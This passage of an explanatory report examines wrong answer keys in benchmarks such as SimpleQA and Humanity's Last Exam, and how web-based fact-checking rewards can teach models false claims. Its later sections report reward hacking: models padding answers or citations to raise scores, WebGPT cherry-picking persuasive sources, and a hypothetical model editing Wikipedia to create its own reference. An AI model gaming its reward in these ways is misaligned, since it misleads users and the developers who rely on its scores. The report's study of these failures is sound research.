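These contradictions also get into datasets built from Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims that people checked against Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicted 7.3% (±0.5 points) of the claims labelled as supported. One such claim says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table gives the date as 1492, the year he was born, so somebody may have entered the wrong date from his biography. A checker that found the table could reasonably answer "refuted",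 but that answer would count as wrong against the FEVEROUS label.

The figure for AmbigQA was 4.0%, with a margin of 1.1 points. AmbigQA's questions were rewritten to have only one answer each, so a second answer elsewhere in Wikipedia undermines that design.

### AI-written pages

AI-written pages could make reference texts less reliable. If somebody copies a false AI answer into an article, a checker may later find the article and accept the same false claim, a new form of circular reporting. This forecast is plausible, but the 3.3% figure doesn't test it, because Semnani and colleagues examined one copy of Wikipedia and didn't separate AI-written text from the rest. Shah and Ozgur's experiment with invented websites measured how much harm one false article can do when it tops the search results, but not how often such articles appear.

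Semnani and colleagues predict the opposite, a "virtuous cycle" in which language models help people clean up the texts that later models learn from. They have some evidence that models can help with the cleanup. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose. But the researchers picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, and they didn't measure whether Wikipedia or any model improved afterwards.

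The researchers could learn more by running the same search on copies of Wikipedia from before and after chatbots became common. A higher rate of contradictions in the newer copy wouldn't prove that AI caused the increase, so they would also need to trace who added them and how.

### SimpleQA and its corrected version

An answer key can be wrong even when its makers checked every answer. In OpenAI's SimpleQA, each of the 4,326 questions came with at least two web sources from different raters. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) still found incorrect answers, ambiguous questions, and dead or irrelevant links in the dataset.

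The researchers, who work at Google, first cut the set to 1,218 questions, partly by removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics. They then used several AI models with web search, along with the original links, to find sources that disagreed. If the answer was a name, date or other non-numeric fact, they corrected it where they could and dropped the question if it was ambiguous or its sources gave different answers. If the answer was a number, they dropped the question unless the sources agreed with the key to within 5%. The table shows how the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed. The score combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it tried to answer.

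| Stage | Questions left | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before resolving conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After resolving non-numeric conflicts | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After resolving numeric conflicts | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing some easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Gemini's score rose by 4.4 points before the last step, although the model hadn't changed. Some of the gain came from more lenient marking. For example, a model gave 2,111,532 as the number of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The answer key had 2,111,578, so the answer was marked wrong under the old grading for a difference of 46 visitors.

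The new range for that question is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, which seems too wide when the question asks for the exact number. Ranges can also hide a real disagreement. The key says the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour was 105 km long, but a model answered that extreme heat had cut it to 103 km. Haas and colleagues now accept anything from 103 to 107 km, so the model's answer counts as correct, but the actual distance remains unsettled.

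The researchers dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions (about 12%) because of conflicts, but this isn't SimpleQA's error rate. Some of those questions were only ambiguous, and the researchers corrected some other questions' wrong keys and kept them in the set. They had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which would tend to concentrate any wrong keys in the sample.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

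The same selection effect is stronger in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its makers wanted questions that leading models couldn't answer. A wrong key makes a question look difficult, because even a model that solves it correctly seems to fail. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail all of these but only 20% of the sound questions. If the makers keep only the questions that models fail, the share with wrong keys rises to

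0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when checked against published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse criticised the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question, and released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

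Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded in a later version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They confirm a five-minute limit on review, and describe a bug bounty for reporting errors and a process that lets question writers answer objections. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

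The 18% and 29% figures are closer than they look. Most of the gap disappears if one expert's objection is enough to count against an answer, and FutureHouse counted misleading answers as well as wrong ones. The expert who objects may also be mistaken, so disagreement doesn't prove an error. But even the makers' lowest figure is large enough to affect comparisons between models whose scores differ by a few points.

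Other researchers have found similar problems in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Some other questions had more than one good answer. The answer to one question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of loading cycles assumed. The key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that assumes one million is marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

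The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution, and several AI models tried each question eight times. The team accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions fixed only the written solution or the formatting, and many uncertain items need a specialist, so the 73% of items that were revised or uncertain is not the error rate of the answer key.

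### What a wrong key does to a score

A wrong key takes a point from every model that answers correctly. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having another model draft the text. The main model accepts each drafted word with probability

min(1, P_main / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give the word. The question asked how often the main model accepts words if both models are the same. The probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The key said less than 1, because small differences in how the hardware calculates can change the probabilities slightly. A model that gave the right theoretical answer would lose the point.

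When Zhai and colleagues corrected such items, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only items whose question or answer they had revised, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole text-only exam. AI models had suggested some of the corrections and experts made the final decisions, so part of the gain may have come from experts favouring the models' suggestions. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes one of the model families they tested, but models from other companies gained by similar amounts.

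Wrong keys can also reverse a ranking if one model has learned the same errors. Suppose a test has 100 questions and ten wrong keys:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 questions with sound keys | 85 | 88 |
| Right answers to the 10 questions with wrong keys | 10 | 2 |
| Answers that match the 10 wrong keys | 0 | 8 |
| Answers that are actually right | 95 | 90 |
| Score on the test | 85 | 96 |

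Model B scores 11 points higher although Model A is more accurate. This is most likely to happen if the test's makers took their answers from a text in Model B's training data, such as Wikipedia. Wrong keys also matter more as models improve. If 10% of keys are wrong, a model that is always right can't score above 90%, and a higher score suggests that the model is reproducing some of the errors.

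### Finding the wrong keys

A low-effort way to find wrong keys is to re-check the questions that nearly every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, did this with a set of 73 multiple-choice questions from three exams. When at most one model matched the key, the researchers compared the question with the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other re-checked questions were mostly difficult, or depended on an image or another question.

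This shows why disagreement should trigger a review, not an automatic correction. Zhai and colleagues followed the same rule. They could send an item back to experts if strong models repeatedly failed it, but they didn't treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. They also found that models became more confident, by about 2 to 11 percentage points on average, after the researchers fixed faulty questions, so low confidence could help identify badly worded ones.

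If reviewers re-check only the questions that models failed, they miss cases where most models gave the same wrong answer as the key and were marked correct. Corrections then mostly raise scores, because reviewers find the key errors that lowered them. Reviewing a random sample of the other questions would show roughly how many undetected errors remain.

Reviewers also have to check a dataset's answers against outside sources. In an audit of *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading text, two annotators passed 149 of 150 items, but the audit assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts fitted them. The 99% pass rate is therefore good evidence that the researchers built the items as intended, but it doesn't show whether the answers are true.

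An appeal lets a developer or user challenge a key with evidence, as in the bug bounty for Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewer should ideally see the key and the challenger's answer without knowing which is which, because people tend to defer to an official answer. The reviewer can then keep the key, replace it, accept several answers or remove the question. Accepting answers based on either standard assumption would be fairest for the metal fatigue question.

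After a successful appeal, the test's makers should re-grade every model, since others may have lost the same point or gained one by repeating the key's error. They should also state which version of the key they used for each score. Otherwise, a reader could mistake GPT-5.2's ten-point gain on the corrected exam for an improvement in the model.

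## What happens in training when any one supporting source is enough?

Errors in an answer key distort a model's score. If developers use a checker's verdicts as training rewards, errors on web pages can also change what the model says. The risk is greatest under an any-support rule, which passes a claim if at least one source supports it, even if that source is unreliable or others contradict it.

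### From a bad page to a repeated claim

Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model that answered questions from memory, and used VeriScore to check its answers against Google results. Their procedure shows how a mistake on one page could reach a model. Suppose a training question is about the invented Ostwick Museum, which opened in 1913, and a local newspaper has printed 1931:

1. The model writes four answers, each with ten claims. One answer gives 1931 as the opening year.
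2. The checker searches Google for the claim that the museum opened in 1931. The query contains the wrong year, which helps the newspaper's page rank well.
3. The page supports the claim and no other result mentions the year, so the checker labels the claim "supported".
4. Nine claims in this answer pass, compared with eight in each of the other three. It earns 9/11, or 0.82, for accuracy, and the others earn 8/11, or 0.73.
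5. Training compares each answer with the average of the four, which is 0.75. The answer with the wrong year is 0.07 above average, so training makes its wording more likely, including "1931". The other three are 0.02 below average and become less likely.
6. The next time somebody asks about the museum, the model is slightly more likely to say 1931.

The example leaves out the reward's other terms. If all four answers had given the wrong year, the extra credit would have cancelled out in step 5. If one answer had given 1913 and the checker had found the museum's own page, both years would have passed and the reward wouldn't have favoured either. If the checker had missed that page, the reward would have favoured the wrong year.

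One update changes a model very little, and a small museum might come up in only one of about 4,000 training questions. An error that affects many questions has more chances to influence the model.

### Rules that accept one supporter

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores collections of documents and writes reports with citations. Its evaluation uses an explicit any-support rule, which gives each claim the highest score that any of its cited sources earns. If three sources score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the claim scores 0.9.

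This is a reasonable metric for evaluation, but it is not a training reward. A writer may cite one source for a figure and another for background, and an average would penalize the background source. Nomad's test collections also consist of UN and World Health Organization reports and research papers, which are safer than random web pages, although the system can search the web.

The metric would be riskier as a reward because it takes the maximum score among a claim's citations, so adding a citation can never lower the result. Nomad makes a final pass over each report to add missing citations and remove invented ones. The reward could credit the additions, but not the removal of a bad citation from a claim that also has a good one.

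*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a related weakness in a score it calls faithfulness. A claim passes if a model estimates at least a 50% chance that the cited source supports it, so a simple system can score well while citing the wrong sources. To correct this, the paper multiplies faithfulness by the share of the right sources that the system cited. A system with 90% faithfulness that cites 30% of the right sources then scores 0.27. This method requires a list of the right sources, which developers rarely have for open-ended questions.

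SAFE and VeriScore are harder to classify because part of the combining happens inside a language model, which reads a set of search results for each claim and gives a verdict. Song and colleagues told VeriScore's model to count a claim as supported if each part has at least one supporting result and no contradicting ones. Search results disagreed about only 7 of the 320 claims that people labelled, so the second condition rarely mattered. Conflicts may be more common on the web than in this sample, because VeriScore searches for the claim's own words and reads only short snippets.

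The instructions for VeriScore's model also mention whether each link leads to a trustworthy source. Song and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human ones, but the comparison doesn't show how much this instruction affected the model's verdicts.

### How false acceptances add up

Suppose a claim is false and each passage the checker reads has a probability ε of wrongly supporting it, either because the page is wrong or because the checker misreads it. One passage fails to support the claim with probability 1 − ε. If the passages are independent, all k of them fail to support it with probability (1 − ε)^k. An any-support rule passes the claim in every other case:

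false acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

The table also shows a stricter rule that requires two supporters:

| Probability that a passage wrongly supports the claim (ε) | One passage | Five passages | Ten passages | Ten passages, two supporters required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 85% |

When one supporting source is enough to pass a claim, reading more pages makes the checker more likely to pass a false one. A majority vote instead becomes more reliable with more sources, as long as they are independent and mostly accurate.

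Requiring two supporting passages helps a lot when ε is 5%, but copying can undo the gain. Suppose the ten passages are five originals and one copy of each. Any original that wrongly supports a claim then has a copy that supports it too, so the two-supporter rule passes 23% of false claims, the same share as the any-support rule.

The stricter rule also rejects more true claims. For training, the important figure is the gap between the share of true claims that pass and the share of false claims that pass. Suppose each of ten independent passages has a 30% probability of supporting a well-documented true claim, and a 10% probability of supporting an obscure one:

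| With ten passages and ε = 5% | One supporter enough | Two supporters required |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass | 40% | 9% |
| Well-documented true claims that pass | 97% | 85% |
| Gap for well-documented claims | 57 points | 76 points |
| Obscure true claims that pass | 65% | 26% |
| Gap for obscure claims | 25 points | 18 points |

Requiring a second supporting source makes the reward better at separating true claims from false ones when the claims are well documented, but worse when they are obscure. A developer who looked only at the false acceptance rate would miss this.

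Common misconceptions are the hardest case. If 30% of passages support a misconception, it will pass a check against ten passages 97% of the time. Even if true claims always passed, their pass rate would be only 3 percentage points higher. Replacing the misconception with a true claim in a ten-claim answer would then raise the expected accuracy reward by less than 0.003. At an ε of 5%, the same replacement would raise it by about 0.054, roughly 20 times as much.

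A model could also raise its reward without making more true claims, by replacing false claims that few pages repeat with false claims that many pages repeat.

Using one average ε for every claim hides this problem. Suppose half of the false claims have no supporting passage, and each passage has a 10% probability of supporting any given claim in the other half. The average is still 5%, but with ten passages, 33% of the false claims now pass instead of 40%. All of the false acceptances are in the second half, and those claims are likely to pass again whenever the model repeats them.

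*MIRAGE* (2026), a method for protecting AI answers from misinformation in their sources, scores a claim higher for each additional supporting source, but each one adds less than the one before. A claim with n independent supporting sources gets ln(1 + n) points, plus half of a trust rating for the website and a small bonus for search rank. The first source adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Trust ratings run from 0.20 to 0.90, so they can change the score by at most 0.35.

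According to the paper, these weights are meant to ensure that a site's reputation never outweighs one more supporter. This holds only for the first two supporters, because the third adds less than 0.35. The score also depends on correctly identifying independent sources, since a copy that the system mistakes for an original adds as much as an original would.

### What training on VeriScore changed

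The model that Chen and colleagues trained improved a great deal by VeriScore's standards. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's:

| What the reward measured | Claims that passed | Passed claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
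| Share of claims that pass | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share that pass, and amount of detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share that pass, and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the best VeriScore results did worst when GPT-4o judged its answers. It had learned to add general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward while the quality that the reward should measure falls.

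Chen and colleagues could detect and fix this problem because they measured relevance separately, but they had no separate measure of truth. They used different language models to run VeriScore in training and in the final evaluation, which they describe as partial evidence that the trained model hadn't just learned one checker's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore searched Google, so the same false page could mislead both.

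The rise from 45.0% to 68.1% is therefore good evidence that the model learned to make claims that VeriScore passes. Many of the additional passed claims are probably true, but the figures don't show how many. Chen and colleagues left out human checking because of its cost, which they put at about $4 per answer. Checking even 200 answers, for about $800, would have given a rough estimate of how often passed claims were false.

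### Choosing convincing references

A model that picks its own sources can also raise its reward by choosing ones that will persuade raters, whether or not they fairly represent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's training encouraged this kind of cherry-picking. WebGPT's raters assessed how trustworthy each source was, but they saw only the passages the model had quoted.

WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions before it answered, but a rater who sees one supporting passage may treat it as a single piece of evidence with a low ε. If a model reads ten pages and quotes the only one that agrees with its claim, the false acceptance rate is the one the formula gives for ten pages, even though the rater sees only one passage.

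WebGPT's best version also wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. If 1% of answers rest on a misleading but unusually convincing page, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 64 will, and the reward model may well score that answer highest.

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question and gave answers that seemed to be influenced by the question's stance. They expected cherry-picking to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They argued this well but didn't measure how often WebGPT ignored opposing pages, so their warning is more a prediction than an experimental result.

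WebGPT's developers also considered the more extreme possibility that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. They thought training would probably reinforce this if the model ever stumbled on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because it could only search and follow links. Under an any-support rule, an agent with broader access would need to create only one such page.

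### An experiment on optimistic checkers

Reward hacking on web claims is hard to measure because nobody knows the true quality of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying explanations of access policy decisions instead of web claims. Access policies are the rules that determine whether a computer system allows or blocks a request.

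Each request had ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determined each decision. A four-billion-parameter model explained decisions by citing features. The true score rose when the model cited the features that mattered and fell when it cited irrelevant ones.

The researchers then trained the model with a flawed reward, which measured only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when only three mattered. On new test cases, the flawed reward reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the researchers trained the model on the true score instead,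 that score averaged 0.871.

A reward that took the maximum over cited sources would create the same incentive, because irrelevant or contradictory citations would not lower the reward. The comparison is limited, however, because a reader can easily notice a padded list of reasons but not that a model has ignored nine pages and cited the tenth.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different software and settings, including another model, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. The model trained on the flawed reward always ended below the one trained on the true score, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The difference was more than two standard errors in seven of the ten runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

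Some flawed rewards did no measurable harm. One used an outdated copy of the policy with a rule missing. Depending on which rule was missing, this changed between 2% and 10% of decisions, but the trained models still scored 0.875 and 0.840, about as well as those trained on the true score. The outdated copy often gave the wrong number of points but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

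If an outdated web page lowers the scores of all four answers to a question equally, training can still favour the best one. But the Ostwick Museum's outdated staff page reverses a ranking, because it supports the claim that Lena Varga is director and not the claim that names her successor.

### When errors do little harm

Many experiments have found that training can tolerate a surprisingly unreliable checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, most of them in mathematics and programming, and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the number.

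The chance of a random error may depend on whether the answer is correct, but not on the question or on anything else about the answer. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

For random errors, the learning signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

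J is the same gap as in the table of true and false claims, written as a fraction. If J is positive, the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. In practice, slower learning can also lower final accuracy, because developers stop training after a fixed time.

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when it trained on correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

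Systematic errors can do far more damage, even when they are rare at first. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A similar trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the model gained too little from using it.

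### Are source errors random?

Errors on web pages are mostly systematic, because searches for the same false claim tend to return the same false page. But a model can exploit these errors only if it makes the false claims that the pages support. It has a good chance of repeating common misconceptions, since language models learn from web text that contains them. It is much less likely to start out repeating one newspaper's mistake about a small museum.

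Misconceptions may therefore resemble another case in the review. Zhu and colleagues trained models on wrong answers that the models themselves tended to give. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the training answers were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Both losses are far smaller than the collapse in the "python" experiment.

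How many questions an error affects also matters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions. The checker accepted one wrong answer to each question along with the right one. The researchers kept the number of accepted errors the same but changed how many questions shared the same wrong answer:

| Accepted wrong answers | Wrong share of accepted answers after training | Accuracy after training |
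|---|---|---|
| A different one for each question | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same one for all 64 questions | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Wrong answers made up about 12.8% of accepted answers before training and 16.0% after. This increase is uncertain because one of the ten runs went much worse than the rest, and the typical run ended slightly below 12.8%. But with a larger training step, the share rose in all ten runs.

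According to Li and colleagues, this happens because a model uses the same parameters for every question. If a wrong answer is accepted for only one question, training on the other 63 makes the model less likely to give it, but if it is accepted for all 64, no question has that effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each question its own parameters.

If the result carries over to web claims, training might partly correct the museum's wrong opening year, because that error earns credit on few questions. A medical myth that affects hundreds of questions would be more dangerous, even if a checker accepted both errors equally often. Web claims are very different from two-digit answers, but the result suggests that developers should look first for false claims that the model makes often and the checker usually accepts.

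A checker's error rate can also change as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models but 83% from stronger ones. The comparison was between different models, not within one training run, but it is a good reason to keep re-testing a checker on the current model's answers.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Mathematics has clear right answers, so these experiments provide little evidence about how a model would learn from web pages that disagree.

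### Why a rising reward isn't enough evidence

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how a model can become less accurate while its reward rises. Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is then p(1 − q).

Suppose training raises p from 60% to 80%, while q rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has gone up by a third, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 48%. In general, correctness falls whenever

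p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the loss from accepting wrong answers in place of right ones, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers overall.

Moya and colleagues prove that no program can tell from the training records alone whether the checker accepted any wrong answers, even if the records include every question, answer, reward and change to the model. The checker could accept the same answers in two worlds, one where they are all correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends on the checker's verdicts and not on whether the answers are correct, so it would produce the same records in both worlds.

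The proof assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer, which web checkers don't. But this assumption makes the developer's task easier, because without it some rejected answers could be right, and the developer would also have to work out which.

Running the same checker more often wouldn't solve the problem either. If VeriScore keeps finding the newspaper that printed 1931, it will keep marking that year as supported. The developer needs information from outside the training loop, such as the museum's founding documents or an answer from its archivist.

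## Which reward designs keep source errors out of training?

Developers can't have an archivist check every claim in a training run, but they can change the rule for calculating rewards from web pages. Unlike the any-support rule, a contradiction veto fails an answer if any retrieved source contradicts it. Other designs give doubtful verdicts less weight, ignore claims that nobody could verify, or require sources that didn't copy each other.

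### Paying only for uncontradicted answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built a contradiction veto called binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches Google with a reference answer to each question and saves up to ten pages. It drops questions with fewer than three pages.
2. During training, the model writes eight answers to a question.
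3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. A language model compares the whole answer with the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

The checker doesn't split the answer into claims, so it ran two to four times as fast as VeriScore. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The long-form column gives the share of claims that retrieved text didn't support, and the short-answer column gives the share of questions the model got wrong. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates Qwen3-8B's answers above those of a reference model.

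| What the reward measured | Long-form hallucination | Short-answer hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On long answers, Binary RAR was only about three points better than VeriScore, and the VeriScore run was half as long because further training was harming other abilities. The difference in AlpacaEval is more striking, but the VeriScore reward here apparently lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to stop models from padding their answers, so a fairer comparison might have shown a smaller gap.

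The trained model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0 before training, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The model declined to answer 55% of the items in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions in the set, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

### Why the reward covers the whole answer

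Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the share of claims that no passage contradicted. Models trained with it raised their reward by adding correct but less relevant statements, and their AlpacaEval scores fell.

If a reward measures the share of uncontradicted claims, a model can raise its score by adding safe statements. An answer with two contradicted claims out of ten scores 0.8. If the model adds ten safe statements, 18 of the 20 claims are uncontradicted and the score rises to 0.9, although both errors remain. Under Binary RAR, both versions score 0 because each contains a contradiction, and extra claims can only increase the risk of one.

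Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, by passing answers that scored above 0.5, wasn't enough to stop the model from gaining through changes in style. The model could also exploit a 0-to-10 rating from the checker that Binary RAR used, because that checker favoured certain styles.

Binary RAR has the opposite weakness because it makes answers with fewer claims safer. In one test with a low penalty for drifting from the original model, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used the lower penalty without this problem, so the penalty needed probably differs between models.

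### What the veto does with a wrong page

The effect of the newspaper's wrong opening year for the Ostwick Museum depends on which pages the checker has:

| Pages that give a year | Any-support rule | Contradiction veto |
|---|---|---|
| Museum's page (1913) | Only 1913 passes | Only 1913 passes |
| Newspaper (1931) | Only 1931 passes | Only 1931 passes |
| Both | Both years pass | Both years fail |
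| Neither | Both years fail | Both years pass |

The veto is safer only when the checker finds both pages. In that case, an answer without a year earns the full reward, so the model learns to leave the year out instead of repeating the newspaper's mistake. If the checker finds only the newspaper, the model learns the wrong year under both rules.

If the search finds neither page, the veto lets the model invent a year. This could happen often. In VeriScore's human-labelled sample, even a perfect veto would have passed 128 of the 144 unsupported claims, and some of those 128 were presumably false. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by saving pages on each question in advance, but they don't report how many false claims still passed.

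A veto can also penalize true answers, because a single wrong page that contradicts one claim can remove the credit for unrelated true claims. In the VeriScore sample, about 4% of the claims that had any support also had a result that contradicted them. If each true claim had a 4% chance of being contradicted, independently of the others, a completely true answer with ten claims would pass only about 66% of the time (0.96^10).

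The saved pages may share errors with the reference answers used to find them. These answers came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. If a reference answer gave 1931 as the opening year, the search would favour the newspaper over the museum's own page. A separate search for the question would make the checker more likely to see both sources.

The tests of long answers also relied on retrieved text, so they could miss an error that appeared on the web pages in both training and testing. They still provide some evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to make claims that no page mentions, because those counted as hallucinations. The short-answer results are better evidence about truth, since the answers were graded against an answer key.

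### Results from other teams

A second team got a much smaller benefit when it used Binary RAR as a baseline in *Only Say What You Know*. It scored long answers on both the share and the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B's score barely improved, from 65.6 to 65.8, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's score fell slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 68.1, but the VeriScore reward raised it almost as much, to 68.0.

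The different measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In the original study, the model kept nearly all its correct claims and made far fewer false ones, which should have raised this score too. The teams may have used different questions or settings. The 37.5% figure comes from one training run, so developers shouldn't yet expect the same result from any given model.

Other methods have also been hard to reproduce. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the training for five of them, including the VeriScore reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues but not Binary RAR. None fully matched its published results or substantially improved on the same model without that training. However, their runs were often shorter than the originals, and the VeriScore run had only a tenth of the published training, so the results don't prove that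 the methods fail at full scale.

### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

A developer can keep the same standard for a pass but give less weight to verdicts that seem unreliable. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this by testing whether a verdict depends on the evidence.

FARCA splits the model's reasoning into claims. A verifier, a small model that compares text with evidence, gives each claim a score h from 0 to 1, which FARCA converts to r = 2h − 1. A positive r means support and a negative r means contradiction. FARCA then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If Δ is the size of the change in r, the weight of the verdict is

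w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

Suppose the verifier scores a claim at 0.9 with all the evidence and 0.3 without the key sentence. Then r falls from 0.8 to −0.4, Δ is 1.2, and the weight is 0.99. If the score falls only to 0.88, the weight is 0.35. If the score doesn't change at all, the weight is still 0.31, so FARCA gives doubtful signals less weight but never removes them entirely. It applies each signal mainly to the words that expressed the claim, so one false statement needn't count against a whole paragraph.

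A pilot with 100 questions and three verifiers gives some support to the idea behind the weights. People checked the verdicts against the evidence, and verdicts that depended more on the key sentence were right more often.

FARCA also slightly outperformed the other methods in the study. With a small Qwen model, it scored 45.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 43.3% for FaithRL, the strongest rival, and 42.6% for training on correct final answers alone. Across four hallucination tests, it beat FaithRL by an average of 1.75 percentage points. When Xie and colleagues gave every verdict full weight, the average fell from 25.4 to 24.4, so the weights contributed about one point.

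FARCA can detect a careless verifier but not a wrong source. If the newspaper's sentence is the only reason the verifier accepts 1931, removing it changes the score a great deal, so the false claim gets nearly full weight. If the museum's page and a county archive both give 1913, removing one sentence leaves the other, so the score hardly changes and the true claim gets a low weight. A rule that rewarded independent confirmation would give the 1913 claim more weight than the 1931 claim.

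This may have mattered little in the experiments, which used short Wikipedia extracts supplied with each question. On the open web, several pages often state the same fact. FARCA could handle this better by removing every sentence that states the claim before rerunning the verifier, although that still wouldn't show whether the claim was true.

A more accurate verifier has similar limits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with rewards based on lists of criteria for a good answer. They measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

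Even with the strong verifier, judges who didn't see the criteria preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. The strong verifier applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out part of what makes an answer good. Similarly, a better verifier can't fix a reward that doesn't depend on whether the source is right.

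### Leaving out claims that nobody could verify

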